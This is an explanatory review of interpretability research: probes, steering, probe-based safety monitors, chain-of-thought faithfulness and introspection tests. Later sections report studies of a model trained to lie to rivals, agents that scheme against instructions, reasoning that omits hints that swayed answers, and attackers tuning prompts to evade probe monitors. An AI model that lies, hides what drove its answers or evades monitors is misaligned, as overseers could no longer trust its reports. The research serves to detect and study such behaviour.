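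Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) planned to use this method and attention heatmaps to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a labradoodle is a dog. Their paper, *LLMs Explain't*, instead explains why they think both methods failed. The embedding experiments come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), which describes them in more detail.

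The team took BERT's input embeddings and averaged them when a word had several tokens. They tried to predict three sets of human judgements, known as feature norms:

- The McRae norms list properties for 541 nouns, about 13 per noun, from a total of 2,526.
- The Buchanan norms cover 4,436 words and 3,981 properties.
- The Binder norms rate 535 words on scales such as brightness and taste, of which the team used 62.

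They used two methods to predict the properties from the embeddings. Partial least squares regression compresses each embedding into a small set of combined values (25 for McRae) and applies a linear formula to them. The other method was a neural network with one hidden layer of the same size. They trained both on nine tenths of the words and tested them on the rest, in rotation. The two methods' scores differed by at most 0.03, so the table below gives only the regression scores.

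The score for McRae and Buchanan is an F1 based on the ten properties that the mapping ranks highest for a word. It combines the share of those ten that are on the word's list with the share of the list that appears among the ten. The score for Binder is Spearman's ρ, a correlation between the predicted and actual order of the ratings.

The controls are the most useful part of the study. The shuffled control kept each word's number of properties but assigned the properties at random. The random control filled the whole table with random numbers. To estimate a ceiling, the team gave the mapping the correct properties as input and had it predict those same properties.

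| Version | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Ceiling for original | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Ceiling for shuffled | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The ceilings for McRae and Buchanan are low partly because many of the listed properties are rare. In McRae, 67% of properties belong to just one word. When that word is in the test set, the mapping has had no training example of the property. The lists also leave out valid properties, and *Feature2Vec* (2019) notes that many predictions counted as errors on such lists are quite reasonable.

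The table doesn't support the claim by Abdelhalim and colleagues that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones, or their conclusion that dataset structure, not meaningful semantic knowledge, drives the scores. Across the three norms, the shuffled scores are 40%, 33% and 41% of the originals. On McRae, the shuffled score comes close to its ceiling, but that ceiling is only 0.13, about half of what the real properties scored. On the other two norms, the shuffled score reaches little more than half of its ceiling.

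Still, the shuffled scores are a reason for caution about this method. Nothing about a word can help predict properties assigned to it at random, so the mapping must be using some regularity in the table as a whole. Most likely, some properties are more common than others, and guessing the common ones for every word raises the score slightly. That would also work on the real norms, so some of the original 0.25 probably has nothing to do with the embeddings, but most of it is hard to explain without them.

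The team also replaced the true categories in McRae with random ones. A raven, for example, was no longer labeled a bird, an animal and a scavenger, and might instead be labeled a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, which they take as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning. But the raven kept all its other properties, and changing a few properties will barely affect an average over all of them. Scoring the categories separately would have been a better test.

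In their most striking control, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the scale's name. The mapping predicted these nonsense values with a ρ of 0.71, against 0.74 for the real ratings. They suspect that the many tied values explain the high score. Another possible reason is that the scales' names are the same for every word, so words of similar length have their values in a similar order, and the mapping needs very little information about any particular word. Either way, a ρ of 0.74 on its own is poor evidence that an embedding contains what people know about a word.

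A different measure, neighbourhood accuracy, separates real properties from nonsense ones better. It is the share of the ten words nearest to a word by its predicted properties that really are among its nearest. On Binder, the real ratings scored 0.56, the nonsense values 0.30 and the shuffled ones 0.19. The gap was much smaller with the neural network on McRae, where the real properties scored 0.36 and the nonsense ones 0.33.

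Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that words with similar embeddings also have similar properties in the norms, but that this does not show that the embeddings contain individual properties. A mapping could give ravens the properties of crows because their vectors are similar, even if nothing in the raven's vector stands for "black". This warning about individual properties is fair, but the similarity between ravens and crows is also semantic information. The experiments therefore show that the usual scores are inflated, not that the embeddings lack meaning.

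The attention half of *LLMs Explain't* offers much less evidence than the other half. Abdelhalim and colleagues report that by the middle layers, the cosine between a token's hidden state and its original embedding had "dropped substantially", so a line between two words on a heatmap may no longer represent a connection between those words. They also report that heatmaps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. They give no figures for either result and no criterion for what counts as structured. A few large dimensions in the middle layers could also lower the cosine even if the token were still easy to identify.

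### Directions between opposites

Kozlowski and colleagues make a better case for reading embeddings, without training a mapping on human judgements. For each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the embedding space. They then measured how far 301 words lie along each direction in Google's Gemma-3 models and compared these positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people.

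The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They are harder to dismiss than the property scores because each one compares different words on a single scale, so guesses that ignore the word would produce no correlation. When Kozlowski and colleagues evened out the variance across directions, the correlations fell by about 20% on average. Some of the unevenness that causes problems for cosine similarity may therefore carry meaning.

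They also moved the embedding of a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". Moving a word along one scale changed answers about another scale more when the two scales' directions were more closely aligned. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the change was about 10 percentage points. This is causal evidence that the model's answers depend on where a word's embedding lies, but it doesn't measure how much these directions contribute to an answer when the embeddings are unchanged.

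*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) repeated the comparison using hidden states from two Llama models and found correlations from 0.3 to above 0.8. The studies used different words, scales and models, so the higher figure doesn't prove that hidden states match human ratings better.

### What is available at the input

A model can know a good deal that its embeddings do not contain. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained four language models of about 1.7 billion parameters whose embeddings had no learned meaning. In the simplest version, each token's vector was its vocabulary number in 16 binary digits, repeated 128 times. Training could not change these vectors. A fifth model had an ordinary learned table.

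On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the sensible continuation of a text from four options, the models with fixed codes scored 51% to 53% and the ordinary one scored 58%. Guessing would score 25%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the models with fixed codes scored 42% to 45% and the ordinary one scored 48%. Bochkov trained each model only once, but the HellaSwag scores are much too far above 25% to be luck. A learned embedding table helps, but the later layers can build most of the same ability without one. Failing to find a fact in the embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

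Information found in a model's embeddings may not survive the first few layers. In a small GPT-2-style model that Shravan trained, the nearest neighbours of "nation" at the embedding stage included "world", "population" and "regime". After two layers, they included "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks". Larger models may behave differently.

An embedding can support a claim about what the first layer receives. If the embedding for "tornado" lies far in the direction of "dangerous", information related to danger enters the network every time that token appears. The later layers determine whether the model uses that information when someone asks about the weather.

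## If information can be decoded from a hidden state, does the model use it?

A hidden state can contain information that an embedding can't, such as which sense of "bank" a text uses or whether a request is harmful. Researchers usually look for this information with probes, but later layers may not use what a probe can decode. In 2026, several teams tested whether they do by steering models with directions that probes had found.

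### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no property, it computes

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For a property with more than two values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe has one list of weights per value and uses a softmax.

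The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of hidden states, the one along which moving $h$ raises the score fastest. Researchers can therefore reuse a probe for steering by adding $w$ to $h$.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves the hidden state at one site, whose choice is a problem in itself. A training procedure then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy

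$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the probe's prediction.

The researcher then tests the probe on texts that were not used to train it. Some papers report accuracy, and others report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value close to 0 means the probe ranks nearly every such pair backwards.

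### What a probe can learn by itself

Suppose a hidden state encodes only the identity of the word "dog". A large probe can memorise from its training texts that "dog" is a noun and then label the word correctly, even though the model computed nothing about nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if hidden states preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

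They proposed a check called a control task. The real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is no help with random labels, so a probe can only do well by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

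$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

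The largest probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real labels but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo had learned the grammar.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

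*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too artificial. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the ideal probe simply memorises each word's label. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels, given the hidden states. This measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and how hard that accuracy is to achieve.

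Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could use in their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. One control shuffled the labels among hidden states from the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

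Training a probe on random labels can show how much the probe memorises, but it can't reveal a second property that always accompanies the target property in the training data. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property.

### When two properties share the same labels

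*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game designed so that two properties coincide. Each prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth if the user is an ally and give the opposite answer if the user is a rival. Each prompt also randomly assigns a letter to each value, so no letter always stands for the same value.

With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. If a researcher trains a probe on ally prompts only, nothing in the labels determines which of the two it learns to predict. With a rival, they are always opposites, so any ranking that is right about one is equally wrong about the other:

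$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals until it did so every time. The true bit was still easy to read from the final layer on rival prompts, where probes trained on both ally and rival prompts had an AUROC of 1.000. Probes trained only on ally prompts averaged 0.006 on the same hidden states. Someone who believed that these ally-trained probes detected truth might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide it.

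The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the prompts. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probes were then at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 afterward, which is hard to explain by copying. But the model did not lie reliably in that version.

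Testing a probe on held-out ally prompts does not show whether it will track the truth on rival prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found two probes that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally prompts but had AUROCs for the truth of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival prompts.

### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Even a probe that tracks the right property may be a poor tool for changing behaviour. An example with two numbers shows why. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 higher, on average, for positive reviews than for negative ones, but also rises with the length of the review. The second number depends on length and has nothing to do with sentiment. Among reviews of the same sentiment, both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then

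$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, the average hidden state for positive reviews minus the average for negative ones, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary among reviews of the same sentiment. If that variation follows a normal distribution, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is the best possible linear probe. It subtracts 0.9 times the length number, which cancels most of the effect of length and raises the AUROC from about 0.76 to 0.95. But steering along the same direction changes the length number almost as much as the sentiment number.

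Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the consequences in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used a family of directions that runs from the probe to the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Each direction was applied at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could appear more effective just by being more disruptive. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, but steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

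How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

The mean difference can fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 on, a probe distinguished the two perfectly. But when the team steered the model with the mean difference between them, it made up more answers.

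They also built directions from the output vocabulary. A detection direction, based on cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. A refusal direction, based on words such as "cannot", had a stronger effect. The two directions were only slightly related, with a cosine of 0.12, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this model. Part of that similarity may arise because both word lists include "I".

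Gemma always wrapped its JSON, a format for structured data, in markdown code marks. One direction distinguished wrapped from clean output, and adding the same direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions did this. But a second formatting direction, computed from hidden states, was almost at right angles to the one that worked. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between two directions can't predict whether steering will succeed.

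The labels used to find a direction may matter more. Galeone and colleagues labelled questions by whether the place existed. In a separate experiment, Sadeghi and Becker labelled questions by whether the model had answered correctly in any of six attempts. The model had declined to answer most of the questions it never got right. Steering along the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states did make the models say "I don't know" more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they kept giving the same wrong answer. A direction based on a model's behaviour may be better at changing that behaviour than one based on facts about the world.

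The gap was especially large in Jayabahu's game. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, steering with the perfect truth probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical hidden state.

Jayabahu also steered a Gemma model that had been prompted to lie. On rival prompts where the true bit was 1, steering at layer 32 with the better truth probe moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while the ally-trained probe, which predicted the truth less well, moved it between 16% and 93%. At layer 24, a large enough push along either direction controlled the answer completely. Each push favours the same bit whatever the truth is, so these results show that steering controls the answer, but not that it controls honesty.

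The model may still have used the true bit despite these failures to steer. Jayabahu tried removing the truth direction and saw no change in behaviour, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what remained. The removal had not worked, so we can't tell from the unchanged behaviour whether the model needed the bit.

### The best layers can differ too

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe works best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice in three omni-modal models, which process text, sound and images together. They trained probes to recognise emotions in one medium and found the layer where those probes worked best on text. They then added emotion directions at each layer and measured how the emotion of the model's writing changed. The table gives each best layer as a fraction of the network's depth.

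| Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best in a stable band of middle to late layers, whereas the best layer for probing can be almost anywhere. This conclusion rests on only three models. For one of them, MiniCPM, steering towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect, so its best steering layer could be largely noise.

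The headline figure is that steering in the right place is about 26 times as effective, but this compares steering at four middle layers of Qwen with steering at the single best probing layer. With one layer each, the ratio was about 7, based on 30 prompts. Probe accuracy and steering effect still had correlations of 0.36 to 0.55 across layers, so accuracy was a useful but unreliable guide to where steering works.

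Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found even less consistency in speech recognition. They tried to reduce errors for some groups of speakers by steering a model's hidden states for those speakers towards its hidden states for groups with fewer errors. The rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer was 0.004 for speakers' sex in the Whisper model and 0.64 for speakers' age in the HuBERT model. These results gave no general rule for choosing a steering layer from probe accuracy.

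The benefits were small in any case. Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings, most of which had looked promising in an earlier search. None reduced a group's error rate by as much as one percentage point.

### Why a readable direction may have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation for much of this. They choose a set of tokens that express a concept and ask how a small push $v$ changes the total probability of those tokens. The change is approximately a product of three factors:

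$$\Delta p(c) \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \cdot \underbrace{\sigma_p(r_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \cdot \underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The matrix $J$ converts a small change in the hidden state into changes in the output scores. The list $r_c$ has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The symbols $\sigma_p$ and $\text{Corr}_p$ denote a standard deviation and a correlation across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

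Capacity measures how strongly the push changes the output. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. A probe can therefore find a direction that separates two kinds of text very well but barely affects the later layers.

Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $m$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.5 when $m$ is 0.5 but only 0.01 when $m$ is 0.0001. So a push towards "green" will do little at a point in the text where no colour could come next.

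Alignment measures whether the push raises the scores of the right tokens. If alignment is negative, the push makes the concept less likely. The most effective direction for a given concept varied widely between texts, so a direction that works on one prompt may fail on another or make the concept less likely.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula by comparing cases where each factor was high with cases where it was low. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

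They then used capacity to improve linear probes, calling the result a causal probe. For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average across the training texts. They trained the probe as usual, but projected its weights back onto those directions after every training step.

The restriction lowered median accuracy at detecting a concept from 93.8% to 90.4%. The median steering score, which is higher when the text expresses the concept and stays fluent, rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Ordinary probes evidently relied partly on directions that help with prediction but have little effect on the output. But the plain mean difference often steered about as well as a causal probe, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's results.

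The name "causal probe" could mislead. The method finds a direction that affects the output when a researcher shifts the hidden state along it, but this does not show that the model relies on that direction in normal operation. To test that, researchers need to intervene on the values the model itself computes and compare the effect with controls, such as directions built from scrambled labels.

### How later layers undo an edit

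A push may also work at first and then fade. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the added vector can't simply drop out of the sum. If a researcher adds $\alpha v$ after layer $\ell$, the edited and original hidden states after a later layer $m$ differ by

$$\delta_m = \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m} \left( u_k^{\text{edited}} - u_k^{\text{original}} \right)$$

where $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds. The edit disappears if the changes in the later layers' contributions add up to roughly $-\alpha v$.

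A vector added to a hidden state can also become relatively smaller without being cancelled. In one of Jayabahu's Gemma models, the typical length of a hidden state grew from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40. Layers rescale their input before using it, so a vector of fixed length added at layer 8 would count for about a tenth as much by layer 40.

Later layers can undo an edit by fetching the original information again. Suppose we changed an early layer's hidden state at "is" in the France prompt so that it indicated Japan. Head L14H7 would still copy "France" from the "France" token's position later on, and the answer might well remain "French".

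*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several earlier studies of a related effect, self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers ablate earlier ones. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) tracked the recovery from layer to layer in diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps. Probes could read from the hidden states how far the refinement had progressed. When the researchers altered that signal at layer 6, the probe readings gradually returned almost to normal by the final layers, unless the change was extreme.

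A probe placed just after an edit can make a failed edit look like a success. Bourrel and colleagues pushed male speakers' hidden states towards the female direction in the speech model Wav2Vec2. At the next layer, the share of recordings that a probe classified as female jumped from 8.09% to 99.87%. By the final layer, the share was 40.56% with the push and 39.67% without it, and the error rate had gone up slightly. But an edit that lasts may not help much either. In Whisper, a similar shift was still almost complete at the encoder's final layer, and the error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

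Other edits do change a model's behaviour. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and rate after each sentence how happy or sad the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings well, and adding a concept vector, such as one for happiness, to the hidden states shifted the ratings towards that concept.

A model's recovery from an edit is sometimes visible in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself partway through an answer, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and returned to the original topic while the steering was still active.

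A push at a single layer that doesn't change the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The push may have been in the wrong place, too small, or reversed before it could affect the answer.

### When correlation is enough

Someone who only wants to detect a problem can argue that it doesn't matter whether the model uses the decoded information. On this view, a monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the problem, so a probe can be a very good monitor without revealing anything about the mechanism.

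*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model has already computed the hidden states, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Referring the least certain 8% of cases to Flash reduced errors further. Google DeepMind now uses such probes in its public Gemini models.

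*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a similar success with scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against its instructions. Probes trained on examples of false statements detected scheming in two simulated work environments better than monitors given only the agent's actions. Larger probes with more training data generalised better.

This defence depends on the correlation holding up when the probe meets new conditions, and sometimes it fails for quite mundane reasons. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages its scores over all $n$ tokens in a prompt:

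$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above 1. Fifty tokens describe an attack and score 4 each, and all other tokens score 0. The probe catches the attack in a prompt of 100 tokens, where the average is 2, but misses it in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, where the average is 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. They got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, but their methods did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts to evade detection.

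A probe can also keep its ranking ability and still raise too many false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on later versions of the models they came from. The AUROC stayed about the same, but a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the threshold is still in the right place.

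More varied training data can help probes generalise. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found that probes generalised better when they used an axis built from several harmful and harmless behaviours. Kramár and colleagues likewise needed both diverse training data and a better probe design.

The defence is hardest to make in cases like Jayabahu's, where the probe is perfect on held-out ally prompts but almost entirely wrong when the model lies to rivals. Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled examples from situations in which the model lies, and developers may have none if they have never caught it lying. The probes in *Telling FIBS* partly avoid this problem because they were trained on false statements that the monitored model had not produced itself. But they depend on what the model believes, so they can't detect a falsehood that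 it takes to be true.

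## How far can a model's outputs and its own explanations be trusted as evidence?

Researchers check a probe or a steering vector against what the model does, such as refusing a request or answering "French", so every other source of evidence has to fit the model's output. That output takes three forms: the scores for possible next tokens, the model's behaviour over many prompts, and whatever the model writes about its own reasoning. An interpretation must account for the scores and the behaviour because they are what it is meant to explain. Researchers can also observe what the model writes about its reasoning, but they need a separate test of whether that text correctly describes the computation.

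### Scores, behaviour and written reasoning

The sampling rule reduces the scores for the whole vocabulary to a single token, which discards a lot of information. Suppose an edit to a hidden state raises the probability of "yes" from 0.001 to 0.2, while "no" remains the most likely answer. Someone who reads only the top answer sees "no" both times and concludes that the edit did nothing, although it made "yes" 200 times as probable. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem on the France prompt by tracking the log-probability of "French" instead of waiting for the answer to change.

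A claim such as "this model refuses harmful requests" describes how often the model refuses across many prompts. One refusal is weak evidence for it, since sampling might have produced a different response on another run. A proposed refusal mechanism also has to explain why the model complied with other harmful prompts.

Most written reasoning from models today is chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Since a model reads its own earlier tokens, this text can be part of the computation. If the model writes "17 × 4 = 68", attention heads at later positions can fetch the 68, and the model can run all its layers again with that result available. But the text may still omit part of the computation. For example,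 a model could write four correct steps and then take its answer from the prompt instead of from those steps.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depend on their written chains of thought by cutting the chains short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing them. How much the answers changed varied widely between tasks. If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, it didn't need that text to reach the answer. If the answer changes, the text mattered, but it could still omit another influence.

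### Planting a hint

To look for omissions, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, and ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the answer moves to C, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The usual score is

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it}}{\text{answers changed by the hint}}$$

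If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

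Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across the models, the acknowledgment rate was only 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest that the user favours an answer.

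These percentages depend partly on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's main method searched for phrases that signal an acknowledgment and then consulted a panel of three language models. When Young compared three classification methods on the same 10,276 changed answers, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model might write in its chain of thought that the user prefers C and then argue for C on other grounds, and reasonable judges can disagree about whether that counts as an acknowledgment.

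The visible answer is a much poorer source of evidence than the reasoning before it. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The search evidently had a looser standard than the main method, since its overall rate for thinking texts is close to the best single model's rate under that method. Answers are much shorter than the thinking behind them and omit most of it, whatever the subject, so the gap doesn't establish Young's interpretation that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The reason for the omission makes little difference to a user who sees only the answer.

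*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that models' thinking and answers diverged in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgment rate, and 32.6% for Seed-1.6-Flash, which had the lowest. A low divergence rate is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that never mentions the hint can't contradict itself about it.

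The follow-up also counts an answer as influenced by the hint whenever it matches the wrong option the hint recommends. This includes cases where the model would have made that mistake anyway, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint may then be accurate. With four options, a random wrong guess will match the hint a third of the time.

Even a well-run hint test can only detect an omission. If the reasoning mentions the hint, the rest of the text may still be wrong. The test also covers an influence that the model can easily act on without writing anything, since switching its answer from B to C takes a single token. A low acknowledgment rate therefore doesn't show that the model would be as likely to leave out a plan that takes pages of reasoning to work out.

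### Asking a model about a planted concept

Researchers can see a hint in a prompt, but they usually have no known answer to compare with a model's description of what is happening inside it. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way around this, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey added a vector for a known concept, such as "all caps", to the model's hidden states, told the model that someone might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one. In control trials, Lindsey asked the same question without injecting anything.

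According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injections, with almost no false alarms. Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought at the start of its answer, before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. This makes the result more impressive, because steering a model towards a concept tends to make it write about that concept, and it could then notice the odd topic in its own text.

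A correct report of this kind is informative, but silence is not. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection and that a model reports a fifth of them and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 44%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

An injected vector might make the model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including when asked whether it detects an injection. As a control, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) proposes injecting the same concept while asking a question whose correct answer is "no", such as whether the Earth is flat. If "yes" becomes more likely there too, the model is not detecting anything. The paper also tests whether the model, when told that there is an injection, can identify which sentence in a list contains it. A tendency to agree would not help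 the model choose the right sentence.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Both often detected injections. The Qwen model raised no false alarms in 30 control trials and the Llama model raised none in 50, although a model that raises false alarms 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of raising none in 30 trials. The researchers also asked the models about absurd claims, such as whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Under injection, the models accepted these claims less often than they reported injections into themselves, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole result.

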